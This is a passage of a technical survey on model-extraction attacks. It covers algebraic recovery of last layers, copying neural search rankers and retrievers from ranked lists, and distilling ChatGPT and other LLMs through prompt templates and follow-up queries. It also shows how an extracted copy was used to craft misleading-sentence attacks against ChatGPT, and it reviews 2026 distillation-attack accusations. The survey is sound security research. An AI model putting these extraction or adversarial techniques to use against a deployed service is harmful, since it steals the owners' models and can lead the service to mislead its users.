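DistilBERT's gains in this table, three points of accuracy and four of agreement, are the largest at this budget on any of the three tasks. BERT-base did slightly worse with the hybrid, and was the only one of the 18 combinations of task and architecture to lose accuracy at this budget. The average gain in accuracy was 1.3 points on MNLI and half a point or less on the other two tasks, perhaps because the MNLI copies had more room to improve. The gains are fairly consistent, but the figures come without a measure of variation between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

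The ALBERT row shows the limit of the method, since the learned copy was poor and a new last layer could not repair it. Similarly, when the attacker sent only 1,536 MNLI pairs (1,024 for BERT-small), the learned and hybrid copies both scored between 32% and 38%, close to guessing. On the other two tasks, results at this smaller budget varied widely. The hybrid was nine points less accurate than the learned copy on AG News with RoBERTa, but six points more accurate on SST-2 with ALBERT.

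### Algebraic extraction since 2025

Recent attacks on large language models also start with the last layer but don't need a public encoder. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains a method that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024. A language model's last layer turns a small vector into a logit for each of tens of thousands of tokens. The logits can vary in only as many independent directions as the vector has entries, however many prompts the attacker sends. The attacker can find these directions with standard linear algebra and use them to work out the vector's size and, up to a change of coordinates, the layer's weights. An NLI model has only three outputs for a vector of 768 entries, so the attacker learns almost nothing about it this way and still needs the encoder.

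Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered more of a language model's last layer by reducing the uncertainty about the coordinates. Their model had one million parameters and embeddings of size 64. The time for the fitting step grows with the sixth power of the embedding size, so embeddings as large as BERT-base's would take about three million times as long.

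Even the shift that softmax hides can sometimes be recovered in practice. Some APIs let users add a bias to a token's logit. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) found biases for which rounding changes the chosen token, depending on the original size of the logits. For example, logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, but a suitable bias pushes one pair past 32, where computers store numbers less precisely, so the result differs. This doesn't help an attacker copy a classifier, because the shift has no effect on the classifier's ordinary answers.

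What an attacker on a fine-tuned NLI model lacks is the encoder, and several studies from 2026 recover parts of a transformer's interior. All of them assume much more access than a text API gives:

- Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, replaced an internal block of small image models and kept more than 92% agreement, but they could send vectors directly to the block and read its outputs.
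- Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, recovered similar blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with high functional accuracy. They write that inferring a block's responses from the complete model's outputs remains unsolved.
- Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, proved that an attacker who can submit arbitrary vectors can solve for the weights of a single attention head. With several heads, different weights can produce identical outputs, so no set of queries identifies them in general.
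- *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) solves for the weights of whole transformers, but from internal values that a particular privacy protocol exposes in shuffled order.

Recovering the interior layers takes far more queries when the victim returns only hard labels, even in small networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, needed about two billion queries to recover the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier.

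Khilar argues that better algorithms alone will not extend these attacks to the layers below the last one, because many different weights produce the same outputs. In one toy model, 87.5% of the weights in an internal matrix could change without affecting any output. This is a serious obstacle to recovering the original parameters, but it matters less to someone who only wants a working copy, since weights that never affect the outputs don't have to be right.

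## Copying search rankers from query and document pairs

A search ranker takes a query and a document as its paired input, but the attacker only has to write the query, because the search service supplies the documents and returns them in order of relevance. In the attacks on inference and question answering, the attacker had to construct both halves of the pair, for instance by changing a few words of a premise, and badly matched halves produced uninformative answers. Here the attacker's main decision is which queries to send, but the service normally reveals only the order of the documents, not the scores behind it.

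### How a ranker scores a pair

Search engines commonly work in two stages. A fast method picks candidates from the whole collection, then a slower neural model scores each one and sorts them by score. In most of the experiments below, the fast method is BM25, a formula based on the words that a query and a document share. The neural model is a cross-encoder, which joins the query and one document into a single sequence, as BERT does with a premise and hypothesis, and computes a relevance score $s(q,d)$.

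*Order-Disorder* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an attacker sees only the sorted list of results, because people searching have little use for the scores. This rules out the usual ways of distilling a ranker, which train the student to match the teacher's scores. The attacker also has no relevance value to assign to any single document.

The order can still give the attacker a lot of information. If every order of 29 documents were equally likely, each ranked list would carry about 103 bits, compared with at most 1.58 bits for a hard NLI label. Real lists carry less because some orders are much more likely than others.

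### Turning a list into training data

The attacker breaks each ranked list into pairwise comparisons. If the service ranks document A above B and B above C for a query, the copy should rank A above B, A above C and B above C for that query. Each comparison becomes a training triple of the query, the higher-ranked document and the lower-ranked document.

Chen, He and colleagues (*Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, 2023) used the top 29 documents for each query, which gives 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 comparisons per query. They trained one copy on 200 queries, or 81,200 triples, and another on 6,837 queries, or about 2.8 million triples. Their appendix assigns the two totals to the wrong copies. The larger attack sent fewer queries than the 1x budget for BoolQ.

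For a query $q$, let $d_j$ be the higher document, $d_k$ the lower one and $s'$ the copy's score. Chen and colleagues minimised the hinge loss with a margin of 1:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 - s'(q,d_j) + s'(q,d_k)\bigr)$$

If the copy gives the higher document 2.3 and the lower one 1.8, the loss is 0.5. It falls to zero once the higher document leads by at least 1. Liu and colleagues used a smoother loss, which is equivalent to

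$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s'(q,d_j) - s'(q,d_k))}}$$

For the same two scores, this loss is about 0.47. It shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. (Their model outputs two numbers per document, and $s'$ here is the difference between them.) Both losses depend only on differences between the copy's scores, so the attacker doesn't need the victim's scores.

The number of triples overstates how much the attacker has learned, because the 28 comparisons between neighbours in a list of 29 imply the other 378. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a method for copying language models that grade answers, similarly cautions that turning scores into comparisons produces many highly correlated examples from the same few queries and responses, which the copy may overfit. The method therefore trains the copy on the plain scores first.

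The choice of documents also matters, because the third and seventh results are usually harder to tell apart than the third and the 800th. Liu and colleagues tried several mixtures of top results and lower-ranked documents, with about 400 or about 1,000 comparisons per query. The larger number lowered the copy's ranking quality on the MS MARCO test in all twelve versions. They suspect that it adds too many easy comparisons, which lead to overfitting. However, in the four versions where the copy had no earlier training in ranking, the larger number made its top ten more similar to the victim's. Fewer comparisons may therefore suit an attacker who wants a good ranker better than one who wants a faithful copy.

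### How to measure a ranker and its copy

Two common measures compare a ranking with human judgments of relevance, and so correspond to accuracy:

- The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. MRR@10, the mean reciprocal rank, averages this over all queries and counts a query as 0 if the top ten contain no relevant document. If the first relevant documents for three queries are in position 1, in position 4 and outside the top ten, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. The ranking studies multiply it by 100.
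- NDCG@10 uses grades of relevance instead of a yes or no. A document earns more credit the more relevant it is and the higher it ranks, and the total is a share of what the ideal order would earn.

Two others compare the copy's list with the victim's, and so correspond to agreement. Inter@10 is the share of documents that their top tens have in common, in any order. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) also takes account of position:

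$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{n=1}^{1000} p^{\,n-1} A_n$$

Here $A_n$ is the share of documents common to the top $n$ of both lists. The studies set $p$ to 0.7, which gives the first term 30% of the weight and the first ten terms together 97%. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on the top of the list, even though the sum runs to 1,000.

### How closely the copies matched

Liu and colleagues attacked two cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real queries from the Bing search engine. One was a BERT-large model, and the other used MiniLM, which is smaller but ranked better. They sent the models the 6,980 queries in MS MARCO's development set and trained BERT-base copies on comparisons from the results.

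Some copies were first trained to rank on either a small part of MS MARCO or Natural Questions (NQ), a collection of Google queries with Wikipedia passages. The table gives MRR@10 on MS MARCO, where the BERT-large victim scored 37.1 and the MiniLM victim 39.7. The overlap figures come from 43 queries in another test set, TREC DL 2019.

| Victim | Copy's earlier training in ranking | MRR@10 | Inter@10 | RBO |
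|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 35.7 | 66.1% | 58.6% |
| BERT-large | NQ | 36.2 | 71.3% | 63.0% |
| BERT-large | MS MARCO | 36.2 | 72.1% | 65.2% |
| MiniLM | None | 37.3 | 72.3% | 60.2% |
| MiniLM | NQ | 38.3 | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| MiniLM | MS MARCO | 38.3 | 77.0% | 65.3% |

The best copies came within 1.4 points of the MiniLM victim's MRR@10 and shared more than three quarters of its top-ten results. Earlier training added about five points of overlap, and NQ was almost as useful for this training as MS MARCO. Earlier training mattered more on unfamiliar text, which Liu and colleagues tested with searches of Twitter posts. The MiniLM copy without earlier training put more relevant posts in its top 30 than BM25 did, but its average precision, which depends on the rank of every relevant post, was no better. The two copies with earlier training beat BM25 on both measures and came close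 to the victim.

The victim's quality mattered more than whether the copy shared its architecture. The BERT-base copies agreed more with MiniLM, which differs from BERT in design and pretraining, than with BERT-large.

The MRR@10 figures may slightly overstate how well the copies rank, because the test queries are the same ones the attackers sent to the victim. The copies were trained on the victim's rankings for those queries, though not on the human judgments. Chen and colleagues avoided this overlap by attacking the same MiniLM model with one set of MS MARCO queries and testing on another. Their copy scored 37.0, compared with 37.9 for a copy in *Order-Disorder* that, like theirs, used the top 29 results and had no earlier training in ranking. The overlap is therefore unlikely to explain much of the copies' success.

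More seriously, it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from copying. Liu and colleagues report an Inter@10 of 75.3% for a BERT-base ranker trained only on MS MARCO's human labels, but they describe the figure in two incompatible ways. In one place, they call it the ranker's overlap with the BERT-large victim, which would mean that a model that never saw the victim's answers matched it better than any of the copies in the table. Elsewhere, they call it the overlap between two such rankers trained with different random seeds, which would mean that the best MiniLM copies resemble their victim about as much as two training runs of the same model resemble each other.

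Comparing each copy with the other copy's victim gives a clearer answer. The NQ-trained copy of BERT-large shared 71.3% of its top ten with BERT-large and 68.4% with MiniLM. The NQ-trained copy of MiniLM shared 77.0% with MiniLM and 68.6% with BERT-large. Each copy agreed more with its own victim, but only by 2.9 and 8.4 points. Most of the overlap reflects what good MS MARCO rankers have in common, much as the SQuAD victims with different seeds agreed on most real questions.

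### How many queries, and from where

Chen and colleagues also tested attacks with little or no access to the victim. They trained a third ranker on 3.72 million triples from NQ, without using the victim's answers. The table gives results on MS MARCO, where the victim's MRR@10 was 39.5.

| Ranker | Queries sent to the victim | MRR@10 | Inter@10 | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 6,837 | 37.0 | 73.1% | 66.2% |
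| Copy | 200 | 23.0 | 41.0% | 31.2% |
| Trained on NQ | 0 | 21.0 | 27.3% | 37.6% |
| BM25 | 0 | 18.4 | 22.8% | 31.5% |

Two hundred queries were far too few to make a good copy. The resulting ranker returned more of the victim's top ten than the NQ ranker did, but its lower rank-biased overlap (RBO) means that its first few places matched the victim's less closely.

The experiment doesn't show whether the small copy lacked variety in its queries or had too few triples. Taking 12 comparisons from each of the 6,837 queries would give about the same number of triples as the 200-query attack. If a copy trained on those triples did much better, variety would be the reason. Another useful test would be to train a ranker on NQ first and then on the 200 queries, since NQ was such a good starting point in *Order-Disorder*.

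That result doesn't mean that the source of the queries is unimportant, because the queries Liu and colleagues sent to the victim always came from MS MARCO. Their terms "in-domain" and "out-of-domain" describe the data on which a copy first learned to rank.

In *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models*, Liu, de Rijke and colleagues (2024) varied the queries used to train the copy. The victim in this comparison was a DeBERTa model trained on ChatGPT's rankings. A copy trained with MS MARCO queries had an MRR@10 of 37.86. One trained with NQ queries did 25.7% worse in relative terms, which implies a score of about 28.

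With MS MARCO queries, copying worked about as well as in the earlier studies. Across three victims, the copies lost 2.0 to 3.1 points of MRR@10 on MS MARCO documents and 2.3 to 2.8 on ClueWeb09, another web collection. The ChatGPT-trained victim was the best of the three on both collections, and its copy was the best of the copies.

The cause of the 25.7% decline is less clear. *Multi-granular Adversarial Attacks* doesn't specify whether the victim ranked documents for the NQ queries or whether the training comparisons came from NQ's own labels, as they did for Chen and colleagues' third ranker. If they came from the labels, the copy was trained without the victim's rankings as well as without the familiar queries. The documents may also have changed, since NQ's passages come from Wikipedia. A cleaner experiment would have the victim rank the same document collection for equal numbers of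 MS MARCO and NQ queries.

An attacker should probably send queries like those the service normally receives. That should be fairly easy for general web search, where public query collections exist, and harder for a specialised service such as a search engine for legal or medical records. All of these experiments used real queries, so they don't show how well strings of random words would work.

### Copying the retriever

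The first stage of a search system can also be a neural model. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into separate vectors and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. This design, called a dual encoder, is much faster than a cross-encoder because the service can compute the document vectors in advance.

A retriever is harder to copy if a reranker sorts its results, because the retriever decides which documents appear but the reranker decides their order. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated the two stages as one victim model. For each query, they took the first result as relevant and the rest as hard negatives, meaning wrong answers that look plausible. Results for other queries served as easy negatives. They trained a dual encoder to score the first result above all the negatives.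 The copy therefore partly learns the reranker's preferences, since the retriever may have put another document first.

*SentAttack* (2026) collects more data from each query by sending every returned document back to the service as a new query. For a list of $K$ documents, this takes $K$ extra queries and yields another $K$ lists containing up to $K^2$ documents. The copy learns to rank documents from the original list above those from the extra lists. The attacker also gets query text from the victim's own collection, although whole documents are unlike the queries people usually type.

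The same kind of copying works on the retriever in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model answers from documents the retriever finds. *FlippedRAG* (2025) reports that its copy had an NDCG@10 close to the victim's and produced similar rankings.

If a service uses a public retriever that its owner hasn't changed, an attacker may be able to identify the model and download it instead of training a copy. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) used the unordered set of documents a search system returned to identify which of several known models it used. Some of their queries worked even when the system had a reranker, since reordering the documents doesn't change which ones are in the set. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) also aims to identify hidden retrievers.

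Recommender systems pose a similar problem, because they often return a ranked list of items without probabilities. The input is a person's history of purchases or views instead of a query. *LLM4MEA* (2025) generates artificial histories with a language model, then trains the copy to preserve the order of the returned items and to score them above others. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) argues that training on order alone ignores how far apart the items are. It converts positions into continuous weights, assuming that people give less attention to items further down. This gives the copy a richer training signal, but the gap sizes come from that assumption, because the list doesn't include the victim's scores.

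## Paired tasks answered by large language models

A BERT-type victim performs one task, fixed by its last layer, whereas a general-purpose language model such as ChatGPT takes its task from the prompt. An attacker can therefore copy the way it handles inference, question answering or ranking by changing the instructions. The attacker puts both halves of the pair into a template, a fixed text with a slot for each half. The model replies in free text and may add an explanation, paraphrase the passage or decline to answer, so the attacker has to turn each reply into a label or a span before training a copy on it.

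Some of the earlier methods and units don't apply to large language models. The victim has no separate training set for the task, so a query budget of 1x is no longer well defined. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* assumes the attacker sees only text, not probabilities, so the attacker can't solve for a classification layer.

### Model Leeching

Birch, Hackett and colleagues (2023), in *Model Leeching*, copied ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's question answering with pairs from SQuAD. This is an early result against a long outdated model, but it covers the whole process from prompt to follow-up attack. Their template contained the passage, the question with a request for a brief answer, and four rules:

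1. Give only the exact answer found in the passage, without explanation.
2. Also give the sentence that contains it.
3. Format the reply as JSON, a standard format for structured data, with one field for the answer and one for the sentence.
4. If unsure, give "UNSURE" as the answer.

The second rule helps with parsing because the copy is an extractive model, which needs the answer's position as well as its text. If a passage mentions 1920 twice, the quoted sentence shows which mention is the answer. The researchers also argue that the rule makes ChatGPT show some understanding beyond finding keywords, though a model could match keywords and then quote the sentence around them.

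Of about 100,000 SQuAD examples, 83,335 produced usable replies. Automatic checks removed the other 16,665, which ended in an API error or a faulty reply. Birch and colleagues don't report how many failures were of each kind or how often ChatGPT answered "UNSURE". Collecting the data took 48 hours and cost $50.

The team trained copies on 76,130 of the usable examples and kept 7,205 for evaluation. The copies were the base and large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a more compact relative of BERT. For comparison, they trained a baseline of each type on SQuAD's human answers. They report model sizes of 14 to 123 million parameters, which is too low for the large versions, since BERT-large has about 340 million.

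The RoBERTa-Large copy did best, with 75% exact match and 87% F1 on SQuAD, compared with 74% and 87% for ChatGPT. The weakest copy was about 13 points behind ChatGPT in exact match and 12 in F1.

The RoBERTa-Large copy scored 73% exact match and 87% F1 when measured against ChatGPT's answers instead of SQuAD's. Much of this agreement would exist without any copying, because two models that both answer correctly will usually agree. The copies agreed with ChatGPT more than their baselines, which never saw ChatGPT's answers, but by no more than 10.5% in exact match and 5% in F1. The larger difference in exact match suggests that the copies learned, in part, where ChatGPT tends to begin and end an answer. The team could measure agreement only on questions with a usable reply, and these may have been easier than the rest.

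An attacker who wanted a SQuAD model would have done better to train on the dataset's own answers. Krishna and colleagues' victim model, which was trained on those answers, scored well above ChatGPT in exact match. Extraction makes more sense for pairs that nobody has labelled. Birch and colleagues estimate that a commercial labelling service would have charged $3,600 for 100,000 examples, 72 times what they paid. This fits Shafran and colleagues' argument that attackers with real inputs mainly use the victim as a source of labels.

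### Attacking ChatGPT through the copy

The team then used the RoBERTa-Large copy to prepare adversarial examples. They adapted AddSent, an earlier attack that adds a grammatical but misleading sentence to the passage. In their example, the question is which organization predicted that the Amazon forest could survive only three years of drought, and the correct answer, given in the passage, is the Woods Hole Research Center. After the team added a sentence attributing a similar prediction about "the Bezos forest" to "Stark Industries", both ChatGPT and the copy answered "Stark Industries".

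The original attack succeeded 28% of the time against the copy and 26% against ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues then generated a wider variety of misleading sentences, selected the 7,205 examples that worked best on the copy and sent them to ChatGPT. The success rate rose by 26% on the copy and 11% on ChatGPT. If these are percentage points, as they appear to be, the new attack fooled ChatGPT about 37% of the time.

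It is unclear how much of this improvement depended on extraction. The success rate against the baseline trained on human answers rose by about 27%, slightly more than against the copy. The selected examples may therefore exploit weaknesses that many SQuAD models share. The team could have tested this by using the baseline to select examples and sending them to ChatGPT. If those examples had worked equally well, the attacker would have gained nothing from querying ChatGPT beforehand.

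### Real pairs and nonsensical pairs

The attack differs from the WIKI attack on BERT in almost every way, as the table shows. Scores are exact match and F1 on SQuAD.

| | WIKI attack (Krishna and colleagues) | Model Leeching (Birch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | BERT-large trained on SQuAD | ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo |
| Passages | Random Wikipedia paragraphs | SQuAD passages |
| Questions | Random words from the passage | SQuAD questions |
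| Training pairs | 87,599 | 76,130 |
| Copy | BERT-large | RoBERTa-Large |
| Victim's scores | 83.9 and 90.6 | 74 and 87 |
| Copy's scores | 77.1 and 86.1 | 75 and 87 |
| Cost | $115 (estimate) | $50 |

The copy of ChatGPT matched its victim, while the WIKI copy was 4.5 F1 points behind. The ChatGPT copy probably benefited from real pairs, but also from a better encoder and a victim whose SQuAD scores were easier to match. Krishna and colleagues' QANet experiment is a fairer comparison, because only the training pairs changed. Real pairs helped that small network greatly, but they would presumably help a well-pretrained copy less.

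Nonsensical pairs may also work less well against a victim that can decline to answer. Nizar and Kobren found this with SQuAD 2.0, where a third of the passages don't answer the question. Their victim gave no answer to most of the randomly generated questions, so the attacker learned few spans. They expected a larger query budget to improve the copy but didn't try one. Birch and colleagues tested only real pairs, but ChatGPT could similarly have answered "UNSURE" to most WIKI questions. An attacker could drop that option and require an answer.

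An attacker with access to a modern language model has less need for nonsense queries, because the model can write a sensible question about almost any paragraph, even in a field where the attacker has no labelled data.

### Template and follow-up queries

Newer attacks put more effort into deciding what to ask. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, assume that the attacker wants a model's knowledge of a specialised field but starts without documents or a list of terms from it. Later work calls their method QEDKS. It builds its queries from the victim's own answers:

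1. The attacker asks a few broad questions and extracts specialised terms from the replies.
2. Four templates turn each term into questions about its definition, its types, its function and the larger category it belongs to. One example is "What is anaphylaxis in clinical medicine?"
3. The copy answers the waiting questions, and the attacker picks the one whose answer has the highest perplexity, meaning that the copy assigned its own words low probabilities. This serves as a rough sign of uncertainty.
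4. The victim answers the chosen question. If the two answers differ too much in meaning, the attacker asks the victim to explain what the copy got wrong.
5. If the victim's answer jumps between topics, the attacker splits it up and asks a follow-up question about each part.

At intervals, the attacker also groups recent answers by topic and asks about the one with the least coverage.

These are mostly single questions, so the method avoids having to match two halves. Step 4 comes closest to a paired input, because the victim receives a question together with the copy's answer. But the prompt states that the answer is wrong, so the victim explains an error instead of judging whether there is one. These corrections also make the budget hard to interpret, because the published algorithm allows one main query per round and sends any correction as an extra query, so 500 rounds could involve more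 than 500 queries.

Li and colleagues tested copies on six medical and financial tasks. PubMedQA, a set of questions based on biomedical research abstracts, is the closest to the paired tasks in the BERT attacks. Li and colleagues don't specify whether the copies were given the abstracts, so PubMedQA may not have been a paired task here. The table gives accuracy on PubMedQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, after an attack with a stated limit of 500 queries. The victim, which they call ChatGPT-4.1, scored 75.5% on MedQA and 80.1% on PubMedQA.

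| Attack | MedQA, Llama 3.1 8B copy | PubMedQA, Llama 3.1 8B copy | MedQA, Gemma 2 9B copy | PubMedQA, Gemma 2 9B copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 55.3% | 57.1% | 54.6% |
| EvoKD, an earlier method | 60.5% | 72.8% | 62.0% | 61.8% |
| Model Leeching, adapted | 58.1% | 74.3% | 60.2% | 63.6% |
| QEDKS | 62.0% | 74.9% | 64.6% | 67.3% |

QEDKS came first in all four columns, but its lead over Model Leeching on PubMedQA with Llama was only 0.6 points, less than the uncertainty of 0.8 to 0.9 points reported for each score. All three attacks raised that copy's accuracy by at least 17 points, so most of the gain can't come from anything specific to QEDKS. Some of it may come from learning to answer in the expected form, which a few hundred examples of almost any kind could teach.

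This comparison uses a different version of Model Leeching from the one Birch and colleagues used. Li's team sent question texts from public datasets without passages, so the baseline had no paired inputs either.

Removing the follow-up questions from QEDKS lowered the Llama copy's accuracy by 2.9 points on MedQA and 1.8 on FOMC, a test about the language of US monetary policy. Removing the feedback step lowered it by 3.1 points on MedQA but only 0.1 on FOMC. The follow-up questions seem useful on both tests, while the value of feedback may depend on the field.

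*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* re-ran QEDKS and Model Leeching on Llama 3.3 70B, with Llama 3.1 8B as the copy and 1,000 queries. On six general tests, QEDKS reached an average accuracy of 59.1%, while Model Leeching and simply training on the victim's answers to ready-made prompts both reached 61.1%. The benchmark turned off the perplexity-based selection and didn't test medicine or finance, so it doesn't refute Li and colleagues' results. It also tests paired inputs very little, since its questions from TriviaQA, a dataset built for reading comprehension, come without their passages.

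The re-run does show that parsing can make the copy's open-ended replies less like the victim's. The benchmark compares the two models' replies to open-ended prompts with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning that is about 0 for unrelated texts after rescaling. Model Leeching scored 0.073, against 0.349 for QEDKS, although it was more accurate. It trains the copy on short extracted answers, so the copy learns to solve the tasks without learning to write like the victim. This hardly matters for a SQuAD copy, since only the answer span counts.

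Accuracy in these tests is also poor evidence of successful extraction. Model Leeching's copy scored 61.7% with 100 queries and 56.3% with 10,000. The copy started as an 8B model that could already follow instructions, and the results don't include that model's score before the attack. Unlike a BERT copy, which starts with a random task layer, this copy may get most of its accuracy from the starting model.

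### Reports of large-scale distillation in 2026

Developers usually call copying a language model distillation, or a distillation attack when it is unauthorised. In a February 2026 post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers allegedly targeted mainly Claude's coding, reasoning and use of software tools.

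Anthropic based its attribution on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, with some corroboration from other companies. It says that the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders can't check this, because the post contains no traffic records and only one sample prompt, which approximates those the company saw. Anthropic also has a stake, since it competes with the accused firms and uses the post to argue for export controls. It claims that these firms' progress depends significantly on extracted capabilities but gives no measurements of how much any model improved.

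According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), OpenAI also accused Chinese firms of large-scale distillation early in the year, and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in an April memo. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advisory AA26-251A, which names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk, the agencies claim that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew, but they also call distillation itself a legitimate technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* notes.

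Support from three agencies makes the accusations more credible, but they remain allegations. China's foreign ministry called the April charge "slander", according to 4o4-ai's summary of an Ars Technica report. This reply came from the government, not the companies, and predates the September advisory. It is also a general denial that does not explain the traffic Anthropic attributes to each company.

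One of Anthropic's allegations is that DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against rubrics, which are lists of criteria. This is a paired task because the grade depends on how the response relates to the criteria, much as an NLI label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise. Anthropic lists grading only for DeepSeek, whose exchanges make up about 1% of the alleged total, and doesn't say how many of those exchanges were for grading.

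DeepSeek allegedly used Claude as a reward model, so that Claude's grades would train another model to write responses that Claude rates highly. That model would not necessarily learn to grade responses itself. Copying the grader would require training a model to predict the grades, as *JudgeStealer* does. In either case, the attacker can easily make suitable pairs, because its own model can write the responses and the same criteria can apply to many of them.

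## Measuring how close the copy is to the victim

A copy can do well on a test without behaving much like its victim. Accuracy doesn't show whether the copy makes the same mistakes as the victim. Agreement between their outputs is more informative, but two good models agree whenever both are right, even if neither learned from the other.

### How much agreement two accuracies allow

On MNLI, Krishna and colleagues' victim had an accuracy of 85.8% and the WIKI copy 77.8%. Agreement would be lowest if the two never failed on the same pair. The victim would then be wrong alone on 14.2% of pairs and the copy wrong alone on 22.2%, which leaves 63.6% on which they agree. Agreement would be highest if the copy repeated every one of the victim's wrong answers and added errors of its own on another 8.0% of pairs. They would then agree on 92.0%. For accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to more than 1:

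$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

The observed agreement was 82.2%. To tell whether that is high, one needs to know how much agreement the accuracies would produce by themselves. Two models with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors already agree on at least 81% of questions, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out. With $K$ possible labels, and wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong labels, their formula for the expected agreement is

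$$c_{\text{exp}} = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$$

For the MNLI victim and copy, this gives 68.3%. The table applies the same calculations to the other classification tasks.

| Copy | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Lowest possible agreement | Expected with unrelated errors | Observed agreement | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, WIKI | 93.1% | 91.4% | 84.5% | 85.7% | 94.9% | 98.3% |
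| MNLI, RANDOM | 85.8% | 76.3% | 62.1% | 67.1% | 80.4% | 90.5% |
| MNLI, WIKI | 85.8% | 77.8% | 63.6% | 68.3% | 82.2% | 92.0% |
| BoolQ, WIKI at 1x | 76.1% | 66.8% | 42.9% | 58.8% | 72.5% | 90.7% |
| BoolQ, WIKI at 50x | 76.1% | 72.7% | 48.8% | 61.8% | 84.7% | 96.6% |

Goel and colleagues' similarity measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), divides the excess over the expected agreement by the largest excess imaginable:

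$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracies imply, and 1 means they always agree. CAPA is normally computed from the models' full probabilities, but it can also be computed from labels alone. Using only labels, the WIKI copy of the MNLI victim scores 0.44, and the highest score possible given the gap in accuracy between the two models is 0.75.

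The same figures show roughly how many of the victim's mistakes the copy repeated. Both models can be right on at most 77.8% of the pairs, so at least 4.4 of the 82.2 points of agreement must come from shared wrong answers. By a similar calculation, shared wrong answers can account for at most 9.3 points. The victim was wrong on 14.2% of the pairs, so the copy repeated between 31% and 65% of its mistakes. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the share would be about 11%.

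On BoolQ, increasing the number of queries from 1x to 50x raised the copy's agreement with the victim by 12.2 points but its accuracy by only 5.9. The 1x figures need some caution because "yes" is the more common answer. Two models that both lean towards "yes" will often agree, and the formula for unrelated errors doesn't allow for this.

### Agreement without any copying

Shared mistakes are weak evidence of copying, because most models get some hard or badly labelled test questions wrong. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of popular language models become more alike as the models become more capable. A better test is whether the copy shares more mistakes with the victim than a model that had no access to the victim's answers does.

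The five SQuAD victims that Krishna and colleagues trained with different seeds agreed with each other at 90.4 F1 on real questions. The WIKI copy agreed with its victim at 86.6 F1 and the RANDOM copy at 78.1. Someone with the SQuAD data could therefore have trained a closer match to the victim without querying it. Part of the difference arises because the five victims were all more accurate than the copies.

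Jagielski and colleagues made this kind of comparison on images. Their victim had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, and they trained networks on the public ImageNet collection, using either the victim's answers or ImageNet's own labels. The larger network's top-five agreement with the victim was 96.2% when it learned from the victim's answers and 95.1% when it learned from ImageNet's labels. Querying the victim added only 1.1 points, but reporting the 96.2% alone would have made the attack look like a near-perfect imitation.

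### Agreement on inputs nobody would send

Agreement also depends on which inputs the researchers choose. On new nonsensical questions, the WIKI copy agreed with the SQuAD victim at only 59.2 F1 and the RANDOM copy at 50.5. Both scores were about 27 points lower than on real questions, even though the copies were trained only on questions of this nonsensical type. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the copies are far from functionally equivalent to the victim.

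Some of this disagreement would remain no matter how well the attacker chose the queries. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly extracted a classifier of clothing images, using the same queries and answers but different random seeds. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on images of random pixels. Fixing the seeds raised these figures only to 93.7%, 73.6% and 65.7%, because calculations on graphics processors also vary slightly between runs. Even an attacker with the victim's complete training set therefore could not expect a learned copy to match the victim on every input.

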